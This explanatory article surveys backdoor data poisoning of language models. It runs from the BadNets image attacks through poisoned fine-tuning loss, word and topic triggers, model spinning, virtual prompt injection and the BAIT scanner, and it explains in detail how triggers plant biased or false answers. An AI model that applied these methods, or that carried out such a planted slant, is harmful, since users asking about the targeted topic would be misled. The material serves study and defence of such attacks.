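# Trigger-activated data poisoning that makes language models give biased or false answers

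## What is a backdoor, and what did the original BadNet do?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone has planted to appear only when the input contains a feature they chose. On other inputs the model performs as its users expect. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as they want. Three researchers at New York University demonstrated the attack on image classifiers in 2017, and others have since adapted it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attack makes an image classifier give a wrong label, but it can make a language model give a whole slanted or false answer, for instance whenever a user asks about one particular company. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) use the word "trojan" for the same thing in *Trojans in Artificial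 Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which closed a US intelligence research programme on the problem.

### What a language model learns to do

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. To produce text, the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Models that generate text this way are called autoregressive. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. This procedure does not check whether the text is true or fair.

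Developers apply the procedure at least twice. Pretraining uses enormous quantities of raw internet text: NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. The pretrained model can continue any text plausibly. Supervised fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. Many developers add a further stage that rewards the model for answers people prefer. An attacker can poison any of these stages, but has to work through ordinary documents in pretraining, whereas fine-tuning examples are already questions paired with answers.

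### The terms

A trigger is the input feature that activates the backdoor. A word trigger is a specific token or phrase, often one that ordinary users never type. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the meaningless string "cf" as an example. A topic trigger activates the backdoor on any prompt about a particular subject, however the user words it.

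The poisoning rate is the share of all training examples that are poisoned, and the poison count is their absolute number. The same count can give very different rates. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, put the same 250 poisoned documents into the training data of models of different sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

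The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered prompts whose output meets the attacker's goal, as scored by a stated test:

ASR = (triggered test inputs that yield the attacker's output) ÷ (all triggered test inputs)

The attack success rate can be misleading on its own, because a clean model may sometimes give the same output. The baseline rate is how often that output appears either on a clean model or on prompts without the trigger. Suppose a poisoned model criticises a company in 40 of 100 answers about it, and a clean model does so in 15 of 100. The attack success rate is 40 percent, the baseline rate is 15 percent, and the net effect is the difference, 25 percentage points.

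### The supply chain that BadNets exploited

In 2017, training a good image classifier could take weeks of computation, so many users paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a network that someone else had trained and adapted it to their own task. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined what a dishonest supplier could do.

In the BadNet outsourced-training scenario, the user sends the trainer a network design and a training set, and the trainer sends back weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they keep a validation set of labelled images that the trainer never sees, and accept the network if its accuracy on that set is at least a threshold a*. A dishonest trainer therefore needs a network that reaches this accuracy but gives every image x containing the trigger a label l(x) different from the one an honestly trained network would give.

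The trainer may do almost anything to plant the backdoor, including poisoning the data, changing the learning rate and editing weights by hand. But the trainer cannot change the network design, because the user specified it. That rules out the obvious approach of adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The ordinary network turned out to have enough room in its weights to do both jobs.

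### Digits

Gu and colleagues first experimented on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network trained on clean images classified 99.5 percent of them correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean image could set off the backdoor by accident. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, labeled them with the output they wanted from the network, and trained on the mixture. Later researchers use "BadNet-style poisoning" to mean this method of adding a fixed trigger to some training inputs and pairing them with the attacker's target output.

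In one version of the attack, Gu and colleagues trained networks to label one digit as another, for example a 1 as a 5, when the image contained the single-pixel trigger. They tried all 90 such pairs. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the honest network, and in some cases fell slightly. The backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09 percent of triggered images. In a harder version, the trigger shifted every digit's label up by one, so that a 3 became a 4. This network gave the attacker's label on more than 99 percent of triggered images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48 percent, against 0.50 percent for the honest network.

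Adding more poisoned images made the trigger more reliable but lowered accuracy on clean images. The attack already succeeded when triggered images made up 10 percent of the training set, a very large share by the standards of later work on language models. Gu and colleagues also found filters in the networks' first layer that appeared to respond only to the trigger. In effect, training had built a separate trigger detector within the permitted architecture.

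### Traffic signs

The second experiment used 8,612 images of US road signs, taken from cars and grouped into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The goal was always for the model to classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign.

| Network | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
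|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

To test whether the backdoor worked outside the dataset, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

The table does not show how often an honest network mistakes a stickered stop sign for a speed limit, but a companion experiment, in which the attacker wanted any wrong label, gives an upper bound. Gu and colleagues ran the honest network on the same yellow-square images, and it classified 81.3 percent of the stickered stop signs correctly. The sticker alone can therefore explain at most 18.7 points of the 90.3, so the net effect of the poisoning is at least 71 points. For the any-wrong-label attack, the two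 networks can be compared directly. The backdoored network misclassified 98.7 percent of triggered signs of all types and the honest one 18 percent, a net effect of about 81 points.

The third experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when an innocent user adapts the network. The user downloads the poisoned US network, keeps its early layers and retrains the last three on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in weakened form. On stickered Swedish signs the adapted network was right 61.6 percent of the time, against 70.2 percent for one adapted from a clean US network. To strengthen the backdoor, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-detecting neurons before releasing the US network. With a factor of 20, accuracy on stickered signs fell to 45.1 percent, but accuracy on clean Swedish signs also fell, from 74.9 to 68.3 percent, which a user might notice.

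### Why the clean test missed it

A validation score averages over the images in the validation set. If none of them contains the trigger, the score does not measure the backdoor, however reliably it works when the trigger appears. Adding more clean images does not help. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that for text, too, good accuracy on held-out clean samples lowers the user's suspicion.

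In the traffic-sign case, a careful user's one faint clue was lower accuracy on clean speed-limit signs. All three poisoned networks had this drop, which was 12 points with the bomb sticker, but the overall average largely hid it. To notice it, the user would need an honestly trained network for comparison, and someone who has one has little reason to outsource the training. The Swedish user had no clue, because the unstrengthened poisoned network scored 2.2 points *higher* on clean signs than the honestly trained one.

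Checks on where a model came from were no better. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular place to download trained image networks. It listed its 39 models on a wiki, which an attacker could simply edit to add a model or redirect a link. One listed model did not match its published checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It had 24 user comments, and none mentioned the mismatch. (The researchers suspected that its author had merely forgotten to update the code.)

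Several features made these attacks easy to carry out and measure. The trigger was one fixed mark that never occurred by accident. In the stop-sign attack, the target was one label out of three. Scoring only required checking whether the network's output matched the attacker's label. The trainer also controlled the whole process. In some of the digit runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings before the poisoned network would train properly, which someone who can only contribute data cannot do.

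### Who could plant a backdoor in a language model

For language models there are four main positions from which an attacker could work, and they differ a great deal in what they control.

**Someone who publishes web pages** controls only the text of those pages. Developers collect pretraining text from the public web, so the attacker's pages may end up in the training data, but the attacker cannot control whether a filter removes them, how the developer trains the model, or what fine-tuning follows. An attacker can also take over pages that developers already use. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Reese and colleagues add that developers may keep downloading from those domains without checking.

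**A supplier of fine-tuning data** controls complete examples, both prompt and response, and so has much more direct control over how the model answers. The attacker in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) is a third party of this type, who contributes a small fraction of the fine-tuning data and cannot change the model's design, the training settings or the text that users later type. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of web poisoning.

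**A publisher of a fine-tuned model** controls all the fine-tuning data, the settings and the weights, and is the language-model counterpart of the BadNets supplier. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a person who downloads a model from a public repository and can type prompts and read the outputs, but typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the weights with the originals. The publisher may instead release only an adapter, a small add-on file. In the common LoRA method, the trainer freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the adapted model uses W + AB. A user can therefore start from a clean base model and still acquire a backdoor with the adapter. After the download, the publisher no longer controls what happens to the model, including any further fine-tuning by the user.

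**The model's own builder** controls everything from the pretraining text to the finished weights, and often the service through which people use the model. The company might plant a backdoor itself, or an employee might do it against the company's wishes. Reese and colleagues emphasize the risk from employees, who already have legitimate access. They cite a press report that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code, although details are scarce and the report does not describe a hidden trigger.

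Attacks also differ in who supplies the trigger once the model is in use. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) distinguishes the data provider, the model owner and the end user, and argues that many published attack scenarios leave these roles unclear. If the trigger is a secret word, the attacker usually has to submit the prompt personally, for example through a public chatbot, and the model's owner is harmed. If the trigger is a topic, ordinary users activate the backdoor just by asking about it, and they receive the slanted or false answer.

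A classifier picks from a short list of labels, but a model that writes free text can give thousands of differently worded answers that all count as biased or false. A person or another model must therefore judge whether each answer meets the attacker's goal. A clean model will also give some answers that do, so the results must include how often this happens, a baseline that matters much less for a digit classifier.

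## How does the BadNet method change when the model predicts the next token?

In the digit and road-sign attacks, each poisoned example was an image with a mark on it and a wrong label. For a language model, the image becomes a prompt, the mark becomes a word or phrase in that prompt, and the label becomes a whole response. The larger change is that the model learns from each example to make a choice for every token, based on the tokens before it, rather than one choice per image as a classifier does.

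### Pairs of prompts and responses

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark that compares backdoor attacks on language models, set out the adapted method formally. The training set has two parts. The clean part holds ordinary pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is a good response. The backdoor part holds pairs (x′, y′), where x′ is a prompt with the trigger in it and y′ is the response the attacker wants. Fine-tuning then searches for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

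average clean loss(x, y) + λ × average backdoor loss(x′, y′)

The loss grows as the model's output moves away from the training response. The first term keeps the model useful on ordinary prompts, the second plants the backdoor, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

Li and colleagues also define the finished backdoor by cases, with the model's output equal to y on a clean prompt and *approximately* equal to y′ on a triggered one. "Approximately" would mean nothing for an image label, and for free text it glosses over the difficulty of judging which responses are close enough.

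An attacker who trains the model can choose λ, but one who only contributes data cannot, because ordinary fine-tuning mixes all the examples together and counts every response token equally. In that case, λ is the ratio of poisoned to clean response tokens. With 10 poisoned and 990 clean responses of the same length, it is about 0.01. Even so small a weight can matter, because if no clean example contains the trigger, the clean term doesn't penalise the model for giving the attacker's response when the trigger is present. This may be part of why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

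In BackdoorLLM's version of BadNets, Li and colleagues inserted one made-up word, the trigger, at a random place in each poisoned prompt and replaced the response. They then fine-tuned openly available models with LoRA for five epochs, or passes through the data. For two of the attack goals, sentiment steering and targeted refusal, they drew 500 training and 200 test instructions from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with machine-written answers. In targeted refusal, the model turns down any request that contains the trigger. The procedure for these two goals differed only in the replacement response.

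### The loss, token by token

The backdoor loss for a single poisoned pair is a sum with one term for each token of the response. If y′ has m tokens, then:

loss(x′, y′) = −log p(y′₁ | x′) − log p(y′₂ | x′, y′₁) − … − log p(y′ₘ | x′, y′₁, …, y′ₘ₋₁)

Here p(A | B) is the probability the model gives to token A after the text B. Since x′ contains the trigger, every term is conditional on the trigger, the rest of the prompt and the earlier response tokens. A term is 0 if the model gives the right token a probability of 1, 0.11 if the probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

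The earlier tokens in each condition come from the attacker's response, not from the model's own output. The model therefore learns to predict the fifth token after four correct ones, even early in training, when it would almost never produce those four itself.

Each fine-tuning example contains a prompt and a response, but the sum covers only the response. Training software usually sets the loss on prompt tokens to zero, which practitioners call masking. The reason, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model should learn to answer the user's question, not to predict it, and that a loss on the prompt can lead the model to memorise prompts.

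Masking removes the prompt tokens from the loss, but the model still processes them, and training still adjusts how they affect the response. This is enough for a backdoor, because the model only has to react to the trigger, not predict it.

Fine-tuning usually masks the prompt, giving its tokens zero weight in the loss and response tokens full weight, but this may not be the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 525 models with different prompt and response weights, across 15 combinations of model and dataset. Masking the prompt never gave the best average score. Full weight on both, as in pretraining, was best in one combination. None of their data was poisoned, so the experiments don't show whether giving the prompt some weight would strengthen or weaken a backdoor.

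In pretraining there is no prompt to mask, so every token in a document contributes to the loss, and the poison has to be a whole document. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary public-domain text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens of gibberish. The loss on the opening passage taught the model ordinary language, and the loss on the trigger taught it, very slightly, that this string sometimes appears. Only the loss on the gibberish after the trigger created the backdoor.

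A model poisoned in this way learns that gibberish follows a certain string in documents, and this behavior can carry over into the finished assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that a gibberish backdoor survived the later stages of training even when poison made up only 0.001 percent of the pretraining tokens.

### Matched clean prompts and a trigger that moves

If the fine-tuning data contained only triggered examples, the model could lower its loss by giving the attacker's response to every prompt. Clean examples prevent this, but how well depends on how closely they resemble the poisoned ones.

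*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) built on BackdoorLLM to train a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The training data contained 400 harmful requests with the trigger, each followed by a compliant response, and the same 400 requests without it, each followed by the model's original refusal. The trigger was therefore the only part of the prompt that determined which response would lower the loss.

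If the clean examples had been questions about cooking instead, the model could have lowered its loss just as well by learning to comply with harmful requests in general, with or without the trigger. Anyone who tried a harmful request without the trigger would then have noticed the change.

Souly and colleagues matched their fine-tuning data in the same way, with one untriggered request and refusal for every triggered request. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when a prompt contains a string that resembles the trigger but differs from it. A model that reacted to any odd-looking string would score well on triggered and clean prompts but poorly on this measure. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high in their fine-tuning experiments.

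Matched examples do not guarantee normal behaviour without the trigger. Across the four models that Makhlouf and colleagues poisoned, accuracy on untriggered prompts ranged from 78.9 to 98.7 percent. They do not report the models' accuracy before poisoning, so it is unclear how many of the failures the attack caused.

The position of the trigger matters too. In the digit attack, the bright pixels always sat in the same corner. Makhlouf and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, put the trigger word at a random position in each instruction, so that only the word itself stayed constant and the model could not learn a shortcut based on position alone. A model trained with the word always at the start might learn to react to an unfamiliar first word, and the backdoor might fail when the same word appeared mid-sentence.

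Makhlouf and colleagues also suggest that the model learns the link because the trigger word almost never occurs in natural text. The easiest way to reduce the backdoor loss is then to link the trigger directly to the attacker's response, regardless of the rest of the prompt. This explanation fits a rare word much better than a topic, because topics occur throughout clean data, and removing the topic from a question about a politician changes the rest of the question.

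When the trigger is a topic, the nearest equivalent to a matched clean prompt is the same sort of question about a different subject. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) used such questions, called contrast instructions, to test whether a topic backdoor also changed answers on other subjects. BackdoorLLM includes an attack modelled on this one, but it starts each prompt with a fixed phrase naming the topic. The phrase is in practice a word trigger, so the results do not measure how a true topic trigger behaves.

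### A toy example

Quarrow is an invented island with a white lighthouse. An attacker wants a model to call the lighthouse green whenever the nonsense word "blenvik" appears in the prompt. The question is "What colour is the lighthouse on Quarrow?" and the response starts "The lighthouse is", so the next token determines which colour the model names. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| State of the model | "white", no trigger | "green", no trigger | "white", trigger | "green", trigger |
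|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Trained on triggered examples only | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Trained on triggered and clean examples | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

Before poisoning, the nonsense word makes no difference. Each triggered example then raises the raw score of "green", the number that the model converts into a probability. The strength of this push is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, because that is the size of the derivative of −log p with respect to the raw score. The strength falls from 0.99 at the first push, when p is 0.01, to 0.10 when p reaches 0.90.

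The triggered and untriggered questions are nearly identical, so raising the probability of "green" for one also raises it for the other. In the middle row, this has made the model mostly forget the right answer. A clean example, in which the untriggered question has the answer "white", pushes the other way. This push is only 0.06 at first, because "white" already has a probability of 0.94, but it grows to 0.65 once "white" has dropped to 0.35. Both pushes are weak only when the model uses the trigger to tell the two questions apart, as in the bottom row.

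Counting one-word answers, the attack success rate is 90 percent and the baseline rate on untriggered prompts is 2 percent, so the net effect is 88 percentage points. The lighthouse's real colour matters to the calculation only because the model starts out giving "white" a much higher probability than "green". If its earlier training had included nothing about Quarrow, that gap would have been smaller.

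### One sentence, or any answer with the right slant

When the attacker wants the model to produce one exact string of several tokens, the probability of the string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before, so small shortfalls compound. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the full string appears 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent at 0.99 per token. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives an example in which 50 tokens at 0.9 each yield a probability of about half a percent.

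These figures assume that the software samples each token at random. Some systems instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so a string whose tokens all have a probability of 0.95 appears every time. Two teams could therefore test the same poisoned model and report 36 percent with sampling and 100 percent with greedy decoding.

Now suppose the attacker wants answers that make Quarrow sound dull. No single string is the target, so success is a sum:

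P(success | prompt) = the total of P(answer | prompt) over all answers that carry the slant

The total can be large even when each answer in the sum has a tiny probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on memorised text. When prompted with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model produced the exact continuation with a probability of 0.143. Adding the probabilities of just two close variants raised the total to at least 0.358.

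Nobody can calculate such a sum in full. Cooper and colleagues count more than a trillion strings that differ from a given 50-token text in at most two tokens, and slanted answers can vary far more than that. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) treats a related problem, the probability that a model expresses a given meaning in any wording, and notes that this first requires a reliable way to decide which texts mean the same thing. Slanted answers need not even share a meaning, because one can make Quarrow sound dull by mentioning the weather and another by mentioning the food.

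In practice, researchers sample answers and judge each one. This works well only when the behaviour is common. If the slanted answers have a total probability of 0.01, Cooper and colleagues calculate that it takes about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The problem is worst when measuring the baseline rate, since a clean model may seldom produce the slant.

The total also depends on where the judge draws the line. Suppose an answer about Quarrow has four sentences, and each independently has a 0.3 chance of running the place down. Then 76 percent of answers contain at least one such sentence, but only 35 percent contain two or more. (Real sentences are not independent, since an answer that starts out sour tends to stay sour, but the point holds.)

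When the target is a fixed string, a single symbol can represent it. Makhlouf and colleagues write the target as a function of the prompt, because a compliant response to one request doesn't answer another. Yan and colleagues define the target as the response the model would give if a hidden instruction, such as one to describe a politician negatively, followed the user's prompt. Their poisoned examples pair a prompt that lacks the instruction with a response written as if it were there. The model can lower its loss across many such pairs only by learning the effect of the missing instruction.

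Training on varied responses therefore changes many probabilities slightly without making any particular sentence likely. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* directly measured such a shift in an attack with no trigger. After poisoning, models more often favoured one product or factual claim over an alternative on prompts they had not seen in training.

Open-ended targets seem harder to plant than fixed responses, though this may not always hold. BackdoorLLM reports BadNets success rates of 91 to 95 percent for refusal and 65 to 92 percent for sentiment steering across four models. In discussing why some defences work better against refusal backdoors, Li and colleagues also argue that a single set response creates a steadier link between trigger and output.

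But Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after the trigger, and its success rate reached almost 100 percent. Any German text counted as a success, so a huge number of outputs were acceptable. Almost every German word marks the text as German, but a single word seldom shows whether a paragraph about Quarrow is biased, which is probably what sets the German target apart from a slant.

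### Why the tokens of a fixed sentence bind to one another

Poisoned models often reproduce long fixed strings whole, even though, by the product rule, small chances of error at each token compound. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) poisoned four models with a fixed target sentence and measured the combined probability of its first ten tokens on poisoned training examples. It was about 1.00 in three of the models and 0.73, or 0.97 per token, in the fourth, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. On clean examples, the first ten tokens of the reference answer had a combined probability of only 0.10 to 0.39. Such low probabilities are normal for ordinary answers, which have many good wordings.

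Their explanation starts with training, where the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones. Suppose the target is "The lighthouse is green and hums at night." In the poisoned data, "hums" always follows "The lighthouse is green and", and that opening never occurs in the clean data. The model can therefore predict "hums" from those words alone, whether or not the trigger is in the prompt. The trigger matters mainly at the start of the response, and after that the model can predict each token from the ones before it.

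When the first token makes the rest of a fixed string nearly certain, producing the string is close to a single decision, like an image classifier's choice of label. For example, if the first token of a 20-token string has a probability of 0.90 and each later token has a probability of 0.999 given the tokens before it, the model produces the whole string 88 percent of the time.

Shen and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's token number t, given the t − 1 target tokens before it, over prompts drawn from the training set. Then, approximately:

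Q(t) ≥ ε·α^(2t/m) ÷ [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoning rate, m is the length of the target, and |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. α is the average probability of the full target on triggered examples, and β is the average probability of the correct response on clean examples. The first term in the square brackets covers poisoned examples, where the opening of the target appears by design, and the second covers clean examples, where it could appear only by chance.

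With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and the values that Shen and colleagues use for a poisoned Llama 3 model (α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01, m = 10), the first term is about a hundredth and the second is about a millionth, so the second hardly matters and the poisoning rate nearly cancels. The bound reduces to roughly α^((t+1)/m), which falls from about 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth. Once a model has learned the target well, the tokens are therefore strongly linked whether the attacker poisoned 1 percent of the examples or 10 percent.

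The bound rests on two assumptions:

- The trigger and the target occur only in poisoned examples.
- After training, the probability of the correct token is about the same at every step. For triggered examples this makes it α^(1/m), the m-th root of the probability of the whole string.

Measurements on the four models supported the second assumption fairly well, though the fit was rougher on clean examples. In Llama 2, for instance, the probability of the correct token varied between 0.62 and 0.88 from step to step, while the assumed value was 0.81.

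The first assumption is weaker, because targets often start with ordinary words. One poisoned model's target began "We have kidnapped". Many harmless answers also begin with "We", and after that word the average probability of "have" was only 0.68. In one estimate from 20 prompts, "have" had a probability of 0.17, below the 0.26 for "are". Later tokens were far more probable, with "kidnapped" at 0.99.

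The proof also has a gap, because it keeps the probability that a prompt contains the trigger at ε even after the prompt is known, although the prompt shows whether the trigger is there. A model that checked for the trigger before every token could stop continuing the target on clean prompts, and the bound would fail. The evidence that real models don't behave this way is therefore empirical. Shen and colleagues appended the opening of the target to training prompts with and without the trigger, then measured next-token probabilities. These closely matched the formula for the three models with α near 1. For the fourth, with α at 0.8, they diverged from the formula at later tokens but stayed above 0.7.

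The same property makes it possible to scan a model for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Shen and colleagues' scanner, also named BAIT, takes 20 harmless prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the response. From each first token, it follows the continuation with the highest average probability across the prompts. In a clean model the continuations differ from prompt to prompt, so the average probability of any one of them stays low. In a model with a fixed target, the target's first token leads to the same sentence after every prompt, with very high probability. On 122 openly available models, the scanner separated poisoned from clean ones with an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Five existing methods that Shen and colleagues adapted for the purpose averaged about 0.6.

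The analysis applies much less well to diffuse bias. An answer that makes Quarrow sound dull uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, and similar sentences about other places occur in the clean data, so the first assumption fails. The formula also needs a specific token number t in the target, which a slant doesn't have. Shen and colleagues focus on targets that stay the same for every prompt. When they spread one message over many paraphrases at a 10 percent poisoning rate, the scanner's score fell below its threshold, and the backdoor worked only about half the time.

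The earlier words of a biased answer still constrain the later ones to some extent, because a model that has begun a complaint tends to finish it, as people do in the documents it was trained on. But after "The island is", the model can still continue with either a biased answer or a fair one. The trigger has to keep shifting the probabilities sentence after sentence, and at each one the model may return to the answer it would have given without the trigger.

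## How are triggered answers made biased?

An attacker can bias a model against a company by making negative answers more likely when the company is mentioned, even if all of those answers are true. Because next-token training teaches a model to imitate text, the attacker needs either text with the desired slant or a training objective that rewards slant directly.

### Negative text after "Apple iPhone"

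In an early experiment, described in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried to make a language model write negative text after the phrase "Apple iPhone". They took a small model pretrained on Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned it on about 50,000 Reddit comments, so that it learned to write the next comment in a thread. In the simple version of the attack, the poisoned examples were strongly negative statements that named the phone.

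Wallace and colleagues tested the result by prompting both the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one with only the words "Apple iPhone". They sampled 100 continuations from each and read them to judge which were negative. Negative text began to appear only when the training data contained at least 50 of the poisoned statements. In the same paper, 50 examples that named the trigger phrase were enough to make a sentiment classifier label all 100 negative test sentences positive, for each of the three phrases they tried. They concluded that the sentiment of generated text is harder to control.

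They also made concealed poisoned examples, which share no token with the trigger phrase, so a developer who searches the data for "Apple iPhone" won't find them. With 150 of these, nearly 20 percent of the continuations were negative.

That figure comes from 100 samples, so chance alone could move it by about 8 points either way. The samples all came from a single prompt containing only the trigger, so the experiment measured how the model continues the phrase, not how it answers someone who mentions an iPhone halfway through a request. Bias and falsehood also sometimes appeared together. One continuation complained about the phone's price and then added an apparently made-up statement from Apple.

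### Model spinning

Insulting statements about a famous phone are easy to find or write, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) pointed out in *Spinning Language Models* that slanted text about a new politician or product may not exist. The problem is worse for a model that summarises articles, because the attacker needs a slanted summary of each article, and generating those automatically would require the model the attacker is trying to build. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore used no slanted examples and instead gave the model a second training objective, which they call a meta-task.

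For a summariser, the main task is to write a good summary. The meta-task is to write one that a separate classifier labels as, say, positive, whenever the article contains the trigger. The classifier stays fixed during training, and its output is used to adjust the summariser's next-token probabilities. Words that suit the article remain likely, but those that also make the target label more likely gain probability.

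The classifier takes words as input, but a language model outputs probabilities. Training relies on derivatives, which can't be calculated through the step of picking a word from those probabilities. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead gave the classifier a "pseudo-word" at each position, a blend of all the words in the vocabulary weighted by their probabilities.

The full training loss has four parts:

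loss = α·main(x, y) + (1 − α)·slant(x\*, z) + (1/c)·[α·main(x\*, ỹ) + (1 − α)·slant(x, z̄)]

Here x is an ordinary article and y is its reference summary. Inserting the trigger name into them gives x\* and ỹ, respectively. The label z is the slant the attacker wants, and z̄ is the opposite slant. The number α balances the main task against the slant, and c reduces the weight of the part in brackets.

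- main(x, y) keeps summaries of ordinary articles good.
- slant(x\*, z) rewards summaries of triggered articles that get the attacker's label.
- main(x\*, ỹ) keeps those triggered summaries close to normal ones, so that they still describe the article.
- slant(x, z̄) pushes summaries of ordinary articles away from the attacker's slant.

In effect, this loss raises the total probability of all outputs that the classifier would label as the attacker wants, without giving the model a slanted text to imitate.

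The term main(x\*, ỹ) preserves the output's ordinary quality. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed the bracketed part, the classifier rated nearly 100 percent of triggered summaries positive, but those summaries shared almost no words with the reference summaries because the model had stopped summarising.

With the bracketed part included, output quality fell only slightly. The main experiment used a summariser with 140 million parameters, BBC news articles and the trigger "Bolshevik". On triggered articles, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2 to 65.3 percent. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, fell from 41.7 to 40.2. GPT-2, a small text generator, shifted much further, and its predictions of real text became only slightly worse. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the classifier rated positive.

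| Task | Original model | Spun model, no trigger | Spun model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing news text | 48.3 | 34.8 | 94.4 |
| Summarising BBC news | 41.2 | 40.3 | 65.3 |
| Summarising articles from 38 news publishers | 48.9 | 48.4 | 51.3 |
| Summarising patents | 83.6 | 44.3 | 91.7 |

On patents, the attack's net effect is 8 points compared with the original model, but 47 points compared with the spun model's own summaries without the trigger. Training made those untriggered summaries far less positive, probably because slant(x, z̄) pushes them that way. Looking only at the spun model would therefore overestimate how much the attack raises positivity when the trigger is present. Comparing only triggered summaries across the two models would miss the drop in positivity when the trigger is absent.

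Another weakness of these scores is that the classifier that judged the outputs had also shaped them in training. Some of the published examples are crude. One continuation about jobs in Scotland used "fantastic" four times, and one summary called an escaped lion "a badass lion". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that ROUGE does not measure truth or coherence, and they left the question of whether people would believe or even notice the slant to future user studies.

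Their attacker controlled the training process. To test whether poisoned data alone could transfer the slant, the researchers used the spun summariser to write 79,960 positive summaries of triggered articles and added them to the 204,045 clean examples. A fresh model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries of 53.7 percent of triggered articles, compared with 41.2 percent for the original model. The slant was about half as strong as in the spun summariser, and the poisoned examples made up 28 percent of the training data.

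### A hidden instruction tied to a topic

By 2023 the difficulty of finding slanted examples had mostly gone, because a commercial model would write a slanted answer when told to. For virtual prompt injection, the hidden-instruction method of Yan and colleagues, a stronger model wrote the poisoned answers. The formal definition of the backdoored model M covers two cases:

M(x) = a response to x followed by p, if x belongs to X_t

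M(x) = a response to x, otherwise

Here x is the user's instruction and p is the hidden instruction, or virtual prompt. X_t is the trigger scenario, the set of all instructions that should activate the backdoor. The attacker can't list every instruction about a politician, so they define X_t by a description, such as "discussing Joe Biden". Yan and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, this makes the method a "targeted poisoning attack" rather than a backdoor in the older sense, because the trigger is the subject of the request and not something added to it.

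Under this definition, even a model that copied the target behaviour perfectly would give many neutral answers. If someone asks under which president Joe Biden served as vice president, a good response is still "Barack Obama", even with a hidden instruction to be negative. These neutral answers are one reason why adding more poisoned data eventually stopped helping.

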